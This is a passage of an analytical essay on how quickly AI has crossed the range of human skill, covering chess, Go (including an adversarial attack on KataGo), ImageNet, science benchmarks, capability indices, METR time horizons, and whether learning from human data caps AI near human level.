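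A three-game match is too short to show who is stronger, so Grace bases the 2017 date on a further comparison. In October 2017 DeepMind announced a version of AlphaGo, trained without human games, that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version had more than an 11% chance of winning a game against Ke Jie, she reasons, the new one would probably beat him more often than not. By the Elo formula, 89 wins in 100 correspond to a lead of about 363 points, or more than eight years of progress at the average pace in chess. The improvement was clearly very large, though games between two related programs may exaggerate how much better the newer one would do against people.

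The time AI took to cross the human range in StarCraft is even less certain. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, counts from the game's release in 1998, because people who write StarCraft programs told him that a simple one could have beaten a new player from the beginning. He counts to December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a strong professional, by five games to none. But AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a sequel released in 2010. Counting from the sequel's release would cut the time from 20 years to eight.

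It is also unclear whether AlphaStar won by thinking better. Many observers complained that it controlled the game faster and more accurately than any human could, and Korzekwa mostly agrees in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019). The year after that win, AlphaStar finished in the top 0.15% of 90,000 European players (Scientific American, *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*), or roughly the top 135, so it still hadn't passed the very best. The 20 years are therefore the time it took to reach a high professional level, and crossing the full human range took longer.

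### Beyond the champions

Chess programs kept improving at nearly the same rate as they passed the human champions. They gained 51 rating points a year in the 13 years before 2006 and 48 a year in the 14 years after. If the best human players had been close to a natural limit, the gains should have shrunk around that level.

The gains did shrink later, at least on the Swedish list, which rose by only 13 points between 2020 and 2023. One reason is that very strong programs draw most of their games. To reduce draws, Stefan Pohl, who runs long matches between versions of the program Stockfish, starts each game from an opening that favours White. In Pohl (2026), Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, is rated 94 points above Stockfish 16, from June 2023, which is still a gain of about 30 points a year. Even with those openings, 63% of the games were draws, and Black won only 41 out of 39,000.

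Pohl calls his units "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks ratings at this level no longer correspond to human ones. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) supports this view, since it rates Stockfish 18 at 4,093 in one variant of chess with rearranged starting positions and 3,829 in another. So we can't subtract Carlsen's 2,882 from a current program's rating to measure how far ahead of him it is.

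Skill at draughts has a known upper limit. *Checkmate for checkers* (Geller, 2007), in *Nature*, reported that Jonathan Schaeffer's team had proved that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, and had written a program that nobody could beat. A program was already level with the world champion in 1994, and it could improve only by losing less often to perfect opponents and beating weaker ones more often. AI Impacts knows of no such limit in chess.

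### A beatable superhuman

In Go, programs far stronger than any champion have a weakness that amateurs don't share. KataGo, the strongest freely available program, plays at a superhuman level when it examines just 64 positions before each move. Yet researchers trained another program to beat a 2022 version of KataGo, and it won 97% of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

The adversary usually lets KataGo build a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger until it is too late to escape. Human players can learn this attack, and even novices can easily learn to defend against it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to fix the weakness.

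The simplest defense was to train KataGo on positions from the attack, which its developer had already begun to do. The team also ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. As a third defense, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network. For each defense, they could train a new adversary that won.

| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | New adversary's wins |
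|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |

Training the adversary in the last row took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the version of KataGo it beat. The adversary in the first row used a completely different trick, which led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. A human expert could repeat the team's attacks on KataGo.

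These results undermine the idea that all Go players can be ranked on one scale of strength. KataGo would beat any champion, and the adversary beats KataGo by a method that Tseng and colleagues call weak, but a novice who knows the defence can stop that method. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle, because they place a player who is better than a champion above everyone the champion beats.

When Go programs became superhuman therefore depends on what "superhuman" means. If it means stronger than the best human in normal play, 2017 still seems right. If it means that no person can find a reliable way to win, Go programs hadn't reached that level by 2024, at least 37 years after they passed beginners.

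### Why photographs took only three years

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. In its main contest, a program gets five guesses at what each picture shows, from a list of 1,000 categories. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts staff and a few friends took the test to get a score for untrained people. The five of them got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The paper's upper milestone for human performance is 94.9%, the score of one person who had practised on a few hundred images.

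AlexNet, a neural network, passed the untrained group in 2012 with 84.7%, and another network passed the trained person in 2015 with 95.5%. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* instead treats the trained person's score as average and half as many errors as superhuman. By that measure, programs went from beginner to superhuman between 2013 and 2017. By either measure, programs crossed the human range more than ten times as fast as in chess.

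Most of the difference comes from how narrow the human range is. This is easier to see in Elo points, with each test question again counted as an opponent. The table also includes GPQA, a 2023 set of multiple-choice science questions that are hard even for people with doctorates.

| Task | Human range | Width in points | AI's gain per year | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 800 to 2,882 | 2,082 | 42 | 49 |
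| ImageNet | 81% to 94.9% | 256 | 78 | 3.3 |
| GPQA | 34% to 74% | 297 | about 240 | 1.2 |

AI improved less than twice as fast on ImageNet as in chess, but the human range was only an eighth as wide. People have played chess competitively for centuries, and many have devoted their lives to it, whereas hardly anyone practises labelling photographs. If thousands of people had trained for years and competed for prizes, the best would probably have scored above 94.9%, and AI would have taken longer to cross the range.

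These comparisons are rough, because a point on a test isn't quite equivalent to a point in chess. But they still give reason to doubt that machines' three-year crossing on ImageNet shows the range of human vision is narrow, since the range measured there was between a few friends and one diligent volunteer.

### Are crossings getting shorter?

The GPQA figures suggest that machines are crossing the human range faster than before. When the test appeared, experts in the relevant subject scored 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognised. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with access to the web. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 39%, and its o3 reached 87.7% in December 2024. The human range on GPQA is about as wide as on ImageNet, but AI crossed it roughly three times as fast.

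*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews several crossings since 2023 and finds that AI repeatedly went from well below experts to their level or above within one or two years. The International Mathematical Olympiad is one of the best-checked cases, because the problems are new each year and the organisers certified the score. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, but experts had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the computers worked for days. A year later, another DeepMind system scored 35, enough for a gold medal, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. Some students still scored higher in 2025, so that result alone doesn't show that AI had crossed the whole human range.

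A list of recent successes makes crossings look shorter than they are. Any crossing that began after 2020 and has already finished must have taken less than seven years, even if the average crossing takes longer. Such a list leaves out the slow crossings that are still under way. Engineers have worked on robots since the 1950s, yet Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 report in which robots managed only 12% of real household tasks. A fair average would have to include these unfinished attempts.

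The choice of tests has a similar effect. Researchers tend to publish questions that experts can answer and current models can't, so measurement often starts when AI is already partway up the human range. GPT-4 was already above skilled non-experts on GPQA when the test came out. Multiple-choice questions also hide the bottom of the range, since anyone who guesses at random on GPQA gets about 25%. AI therefore takes longer to get from the level of the least able adult to that of an expert than the scores show.

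Progress on written tests has probably sped up, by several times if GPQA is typical. But the drop from 49 years in chess to one or two years on a science test is much too large for faster progress alone to explain.

### Which humans?

These comparisons depend on the quality of the human scores. Most new tests have a score for experts but none for ordinary people, so they cannot show when AI entered the human range. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school or its equivalent, under the same conditions and with the same tools as the AI. This would measure the average and spread of ability, although the sample would have to be very large to include anyone near the top.

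Different test conditions alone can make a machine appear to cross the human range. In one study that Margondai and colleagues describe, an AI system correctly diagnosed between 80% and 85.5% of 304 difficult medical cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them look anything up or consult colleagues, which they would do at work. With these resources, they would surely have done better, though nobody knows by how much.

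An AI can also be compared with either one person or a group. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, but almost every puzzle was solved by at least one person. An AI that solved 70% of the puzzles would exceed the success rate of individual attempts but do worse than the group.

The research organisation METR has unusually detailed human data for its tests of programming and related work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, totalling 2,529 hours and covering 148 of the 169 tasks. These attempts show how long professionals take, but not how beginners would do. On the two collections that contain the longer tasks, the professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, so a machine that fails half the time on those tasks isn't necessarily below the human level.

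### The life of a test

A test becomes obsolete when the best systems score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. That can happen long after AI crosses the human range, or without any measured crossing. Programs crossed the range on ImageNet between 2012 and 2015, but their scores kept rising until at least 2020. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in software, the best score rose by 67.3 percentage points in a year, but that rise doesn't show how long AI took to cross the human range unless someone has also measured how programmers of different abilities score.

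Some of the rise may not reflect ability either. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence that models had memorised parts of the software used in SWE-bench, and that weak checks let wrong solutions pass. Errors in a test can also limit how high a system can score. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, have wrong official answers, so a system that scores 90% may have almost no room to improve its score, whether or not it knows more than the best experts.

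Algorithms that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, can score well in tests without performing reliably at work. Researchers measure accuracy by sensitivity, the share of sick patients caught, and specificity, the share of healthy patients cleared. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* gives averages of 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity for eye specialists. The first algorithm, in 1996, scored 88.4% and 83.5%, so it caught more disease than the average specialist but raised more than three times as many false alarms. In 2016, one from Google reached 97.5% and 93.4%, about level with the specialists it was tested against.

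Not all commercial products matched that result. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a later comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans. Their sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than the people who normally graded the images.

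## How fast general-purpose AI models are crossing the human range

General-purpose models such as GPT-5 write programs, answer exam questions and solve puzzles, so no single rating shows where they stand in the human range. Some researchers combine many benchmarks into one score and work out what score people would get. Others measure the length of the tasks a model can finish, or ask experienced workers to grade its output.

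### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model, based on its results on many benchmarks. No model has taken every benchmark, and new models get nearly full marks on the old ones, so a simple average would be misleading. The index uses a method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first applied it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

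expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The formula works like the Elo formula, with the benchmark as the opponent. When C equals D, the model should score 50%.

Because benchmarks have different slopes, the same improvement can look like a sudden jump on one but not on another. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope.

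Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 167. The leading score therefore rose by 17 points in the 13 months after GPT-5, or about 16 points a year.

It is less clear whether ten points always represent the same gain in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the size of each step depends on the scoring method. The essay adds that people design benchmarks with current models in mind, so the choice of tests could partly explain the faster progress on the index from 2024.

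Ho and colleagues also concede that one number can't fully describe a model. A single number works fairly well for comparing models with one another, because their scores share a strong common factor. People's strengths follow a different pattern, which makes it hard to place people and models on the same scale.

### Adding people to the scale

*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, treats groups of people as extra models. The lab sorted human scores from earlier studies into groups and estimated a capability for each group. It used Ho and colleagues' original scale with a different zero point, and GPT-5 scores 2.81 on this shifted scale.

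| Group | Members | Capability | Date AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | online crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | highly educated people from other fields | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | specialists with doctoral-level training, or professionals | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | experts' team scores or majority votes | 2.97 | not given |
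| Top performer | elite mathematicians, top players and the like | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The dates come from a straight line through the scores of the leading models. At that rate, models would take 58 months to go from the average human's score to the top performer's, close to the five years Yudkowsky gave when he conceded that he had underestimated the distance.

The step from domain expert to top performer is 1.99 units, exactly as large as the step from average human to domain expert. If that is right, the best people are far above ordinary experts, and AI needs as long to get from expert to top performer as it did to get from average to expert.

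The level for top performers rests on only two scores. A student who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90% on a set of hard mathematics problems, and the best player scored 90% on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. In a later version of the study, the lab moved the medallist down to the domain-expert group. The forecast for top performers has a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, which doesn't account for any error in their level. At the lab's rate of progress, an error of half a unit in that level would move the date by about seven months.

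The lab also removed eight of the original 38 benchmarks: ARC-AGI, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, TriviaQA, VPCT and WinoGrande. It considered these easy for people but hard for AI, because they test skills such as common sense and solving simple visual puzzles. With them included, the average human ranked above the domain expert. Crowd workers had mostly taken the easy tests and done very well on them, while experts had mostly taken hard science tests. The method rated the crowd workers highly for beating AI at tasks that AI found hard.

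Removing those tests put the human groups in a sensible order but also excluded many of the tasks on which models had been weakest. The dates in the table therefore apply only to technical and scientific questions. A reader of the study objected that average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs, and the lab replied that its results were never about replacing workers.

### Four abilities in place of one

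In late August 2026 the lab published a version that restores all the tests and rates every model and human group on four separate abilities. Benchmarks draw on the four in different proportions, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did.

It also needed more assumptions, because the lab had only 6% of the possible scores, or about six for each model or human group. Many different arrangements of abilities fit so little data. The lab required domain experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and a committee to be at least as good as its members. It also assumed that a new model in a family is probably better than the one before. Even with these assumptions, six of the calculation's ten runs gave the results in the third column, and the other four gave those in the last.

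| Ability | Typical tests | Best models in six runs | Best models in four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | abstract visual puzzles | level with skilled generalists, below experts | below the average human |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | biology, chemistry and advanced mathematics questions | above every human group | almost unchanged |
| Agentic capabilities | long tasks on a computer | level with skilled generalists | about to pass every human group |
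| Legacy question answering | older sets of general questions | below people | not given |

In the six runs, the trend puts AI ahead of domain experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and ahead of top performers by mid-2028. It puts AI ahead of committees of experts in agentic capabilities by mid-2027. The lab's 95% intervals for these dates span several years.

The two solutions fit the scores equally well. They place the human groups differently because few people have taken the agentic tests, so the data hardly constrain those placements. Six runs out of ten also doesn't mean a 60% probability, because where a run ends can depend on where it starts.

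Humans may no longer lead on older questions. Nobody has run the most typical of those tests on a model released after mid-2024, and many older models already scored around 90%.

Experts' lead in fluid intelligence is also uncertain, because the lab has no domain-expert scores on the three tests that best define that ability (ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT). The experts' estimated position depends heavily on the rule that an expert must be at least as good as a generalist. That rule is plausible for chemistry questions, but there is less reason to think that a doctorate in chemistry makes someone better at picture puzzles.

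Every model released since 2023, including those that nobody would have trusted to do research, scores above all the human groups on the science tests. On one set of chemistry questions, specialists with doctorates scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The lab suspects that these tests mostly reward factual knowledge from across a whole field, which few specialists have.

The same lab, using many of the same scores, therefore gives very different crossing times. On its single index, AI reaches domain experts in 2025 and top performers in 2027. When the lab scores four abilities separately, AI was above every group in science as early as 2023, but in puzzles it has only recently passed the average person, if at all. The five-year crossing is an average over many abilities and leaves out several of the slower ones.

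### Who took the tests

Most of the human groups in the lab's first study have only two to four scores each, and some scores come from very few people. The skilled generalists' score of 40% on the hard mathematics problems comes from one computer science student who, according to the lab's later notes, did not especially like mathematics. The human score on VPCT comes from three volunteers, and the one on SimpleBench comes from nine people.

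The gap between experts and non-experts on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, is partly a result of how the questions were chosen. The test includes only questions that experts had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong. Non-experts scored 22%, which is worse than guessing, and experts scored 81%. When OpenAI recruited its own experts, they scored 70%. Whether a model that scored 75% would be above domain experts therefore depends on which group of experts it is compared with.

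Time limits also affect the human scores. The expert-committee score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, is 35%, the share that 40 strong students and specialists, working in teams, solved between them. They had internet access but only four and a half hours, and some of the problems would take a specialist days. Other studies gave people different amounts of time and different tools, so some of the human scores are probably too low, such as those of the doctors who couldn't look anything up.

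All these tests also have gradable answers. Much professional work involves deciding what the problem is, dealing with other people and revising a plan over months, and researchers have hardly any human scores for such work. A crossing date based on this evidence is the date when AI began to answer a particular set of questions better than particular people did under particular conditions.

### How long a task can a model finish?

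METR's time horizon is meant to express AI progress in units that are easier to understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR measures task length by how long human professionals take, fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that rate is 50%.

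A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a skilled person, so the model itself may finish them in minutes. It may also fail at something a person could do in half an hour. The horizon doesn't show where a model falls in the human range, because it doesn't measure how many people could do the tasks at all.

The length doubles at a fairly regular pace, though the pace depends on the starting date. Using the second version of its tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Going from a one-hour horizon to a 40-hour working week takes about 5.3 doublings, which would take almost three years at the slowest of these rates and about 16 months at the fastest.

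The ECI gives a similar result. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At 16 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. The two measures aren't fully independent, since both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark.

METR's measurements have become less precise as models have improved. To find a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it had few that were long enough. It estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. By May 2026, it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above that length were unreliable.

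Another source of error is the measurement of how long tasks take humans. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that counting those who tried and failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the slope of the trend. It would change if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which the analysis could not check.

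Even a steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how much harder tasks get for AI as they take people longer. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take about two minutes. A model can therefore go from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If so, METR's trend overstates how much models improved early on compared with later.

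### Sudden surges or a rising tide

On METR's tasks, a model's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, so a small improvement takes it from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to succeeding at most of them. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, calls this pattern a crashing wave and tests whether it also appears in ordinary work.

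The team started from the US government's catalogue of job tasks. It kept those on which, by GPT-4's estimate, a language model could save at least 10% of the time, then had GPT-5 write realistic examples of them. The final data cover 12,078 examples and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Workers with at least six months' experience in each occupation marked the models' answers from 1 to 9, without being told that a machine had written them. A mark of 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer unedited, 8 that it matched an average worker's, and 9 that it was better than an average worker's.

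Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Acceptance rates ranged from 50% for legal work to 69% for text-based tasks in installation, maintenance and repair.

Task length affected success much less than in METR's data. Starting from a 60% success rate, a tenfold increase in length lowered success by only 6.6 percentage points, whereas the slope Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data would give a drop of about 26 points. They also found that newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, a pattern they call a "rising tide".

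The best models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to 70% in summer 2025. At that pace, going from 60% to 90% would take about five years. The team projects that models will do 88% to 97% of these tasks acceptably by 2030, but regards this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

The same data give a doubling time for task length of only 2.7 months, which is shorter than METR's. This is mostly because success hardly falls as tasks get longer, so a small general improvement lets a model reach the same success rate on much longer tasks. If the MIT curve were as steep as METR's, the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

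The study may understate how hard long tasks are. Every prompt contained all the necessary information, and the researchers told the models to write at most 700 words. Workers said that about a tenth of the tasks would take a person 25 hours or more, but much of that time might go on collecting information, arranging meetings or checking files, which the prompt had already made unnecessary. The researchers found that mistakes in the reported times could explain the flat curve only if the typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5.

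OpenAI's measurements of its own research look more like METR's. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out computer tasks by themselves, had a success rate of 46% on research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026 and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Doubling the length therefore lowered the success rate by 11 points, compared with about 2 in the MIT study. Both rates had risen by more than 20 points since March, much faster than the 8 to 10 points a year that Mertens and colleagues found.

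So AI may advance gradually across office work in general but in quicker surges in programming and AI research, where one mistake can ruin a long chain of steps. The MIT study also provides little evidence about the top of the human range. Its highest mark, 9, means better than an average worker, so a model that always got 9 might still be worse than the best people in the job.

### Readings from November 2026

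OpenAI's figures are also lower than METR's tests would suggest. A 16-hour horizon means that a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take people 16 hours, but OpenAI's agents still failed slightly more than half of the research tasks that take people two to four hours. Some of this difference comes from using different models and ways of judging success, but tests with clear instructions and automatic marking also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark trends badly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

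METR has tried to fill part of this gap, and published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

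Progress may be speeding up on tasks that are easier to check. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, the developer of Claude, with access to its internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, which would be recursive self-improvement, but it is very unsure of that share.

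If AI in general improved twice as fast, the rest of any crossing of the human range would take half as long. On the lab's single index, doubling the pace from October 2025 would bring the forecast for top performers forward by a year, to October 2026. The public index shows no such doubling. It has risen 16 points a year since GPT-5, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch reports since September 2024.

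One possible reason is that METR counted models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this. METR also warns that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make the present one look faster.

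New models keep appearing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in mid-November with a score of 65 on a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis. That score can't be compared with the scores of the lab's human groups, which are on a different scale.

### From the best researcher to far beyond

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses the range of human skill to define levels of AI ability above it. In the model it published in December 2025, a superhuman AI researcher can do all AI research without people. A superintelligent AI researcher is better than a superhuman one by twice the gap between the superhuman one and the median human researcher at a leading AI company.

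A wider spread of human skill can put the target further away, but it can also mean that each step towards the target speeds up research more. How AI skill grows determines which effect on the forecast is larger.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that the best human researcher produces M times as much as the median one, and that this ratio continues to hold for each further gap above the best. Suppose also that AI starts at the level of the best researcher and takes a year to rise by one gap at the current speed of research. At a steady pace, it needs two years to rise by two gaps. If research instead speeds up in proportion to the AI's output, the time is

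(1 − 1/M²) ÷ ln M years.

The table compares this with a case in which AI takes a year for each doubling of its output.

| Best researcher's output ÷ median's | One gap a year: steady pace | One gap a year: research speeds up | One doubling a year: steady pace | One doubling a year: research speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 months | 13 months | 24 months | 13 months |
| 4 | 24 months | 8 months | 48 months | 16 months |
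| 10 | 24 months | 5 months | 80 months | 17 months |

If AI rises by a fixed number of gaps, a wider spread of output shortens the time, because each gap brings a bigger increase in output. A wider spread lengthens the time if AI's output instead doubles at a fixed rate, but only slightly if research also speeds up. The AI Futures Project's model is closer to the first case, because it measures an AI's research taste (its skill at choosing informative experiments) in standard deviations among human researchers. In that model, AI therefore rises faster when the spread is wider.

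The forecast therefore depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure. Shockley's tenfold differences between researchers in the same laboratory reflect luck, funding and seniority as well as skill. Faster thinking also won't speed up research in proportion if experiments have to wait for computers. The calculation further assumes that two more gaps exist above the best human, each worth as much as the one below it. No human data can confirm either assumption.

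The project moved its forecasts earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thinks the direction is right but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, somewhat lower than the project does. He also warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, because small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift such dates by a lot.

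## Whether learning from people slows AI at the human level

Forecasts of AI that surpasses the best human researchers assume that it will keep improving as it passes them. One reason to doubt this is that language models begin by learning to predict human-written text. A system that learns from people might improve quickly until it is about as good as they are, then slow down.

### Predicting what people write

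Developers first train a language model to predict each next word in an enormous amount of text. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a base model. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next.

This penalty favours copying people's mistakes. Suppose that 70% of people answer a question correctly and the other 30% all give the same wrong answer. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 70% and the wrong one 30% has an average penalty of

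−0.7 × ln 0.7 − 0.3 × ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61.

A model that assigns a probability of 99% to the right answer and 1% to the wrong one has an average penalty of about 1.39, more than twice as much.

Good examples also become scarce near the top of the human range. Ordinary people write most of the text on the internet. The best mathematicians write very little of that text, and they leave most of their failed attempts out of the proofs they publish. Developers can bring a model up to an average level by collecting more text, but to go further they need examples that are rare or don't exist.

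However, predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. A scientific paper reports the result of an experiment that its authors didn't know in advance, and a perfect predictor would have to work it out from the description of the method. So the penalty doesn't make the human level a limit. But a model can reduce its penalty far more easily by learning common writing habits than by working out experimental results, so pre-training gives it only a weak push beyond the human level.

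### People as judges and builders

After pre-training, developers often ask people to compare a model's answers and then train it to give the kind those people prefer. People can recognise a better answer than they could have written. But if they can't tell a good legal strategy from a brilliant one, this training won't reward the brilliant one more, and it may even reward answers that are wrong but convincing.

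A broader version of the argument is that AI progress might slow near the human level because harder improvements would be beyond human researchers. If Martians were building AI, their progress might slow near the Martian level for the same reason.

The history of games counts against this argument. Building a strong player takes different skills from playing well, and the people who programmed the best chess and Go systems couldn't have beaten a champion themselves. The argument is more plausible for AI research itself, where progress depends on the builders' own skill. But if AI took over more of that research, recursive self-improvement would work against the slowdown.

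The data so far also show no obvious slowdown. Epoch AI's index has risen steadily since September 2024, even as models passed groups of people on technical tests. But a computer can mark most of the tests in the index, so those tests can't show whether progress has slowed on tasks that people have to judge.

### Averaging out separate mistakes

A model can surpass all the people it learned from simply by making fewer mistakes. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right 68% of the time. With 101 people, that rises to about 98%. But voting makes things worse when each person is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the five has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 32% of the time.

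Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this idea with chess. They trained small language models on written records of games from the website Lichess, without providing the rules or the board position. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. They then rated each model by its games against the chess program Stockfish at weak settings.

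The result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses an option other than the most likely one. At a temperature of 1, the models played each move about as often as the people in their data did, including blunders. Near zero, they almost always played the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

| Highest rating in the training data | Model's rating near zero temperature |
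|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1,500 |
| 1,300 | about 1,500 |
| 1,500 | no clear gain |

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95 out of 100 against them. The first model was therefore far stronger than anyone it had learned from. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably well until they blunder, and that they blunder in different positions.

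The third model didn't improve in this way, probably because stronger players' moves vary less. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 is like a careless player rated 1,500, but that more than carelessness separates a player rated 1,500 from one rated 2,000. Voting can remove individual players' slips, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that all the players share.

They also prove that a model can beat all its teachers overall if each teacher is good at a different part of the subject. This helps a model that learns from specialists in every field. But they stress that their experiment is no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

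### Learning without human games

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo, without human games, so it had no human moves to average. It began by playing random moves against itself. At each turn, a search looked ahead and usually found a better move than the neural network's first guess. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choice and the winner of the game, which made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

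DeepMind also trained a similar network on games by strong human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but within a day the self-taught network was the stronger player. In Go, at least, imitating experts was a different goal from playing well.

*Limits to Learning*, an online essay, argues that AI won't overtake people as quickly in other subjects as it did in Go. It says AlphaGo Zero passed centuries of human experience in days because self-play gave it almost unlimited data, and that the wider world has no similar source. According to the essay, even human intelligence depends mostly on what earlier people discovered by trial and error, and AI will need the same slow process. The point about self-play is strong for Go, where the rules define every legal move and decide who won. How far the essay's conclusion applies elsewhere depends on how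 many other subjects have a quick and reliable test of success.

### Rewarding right answers

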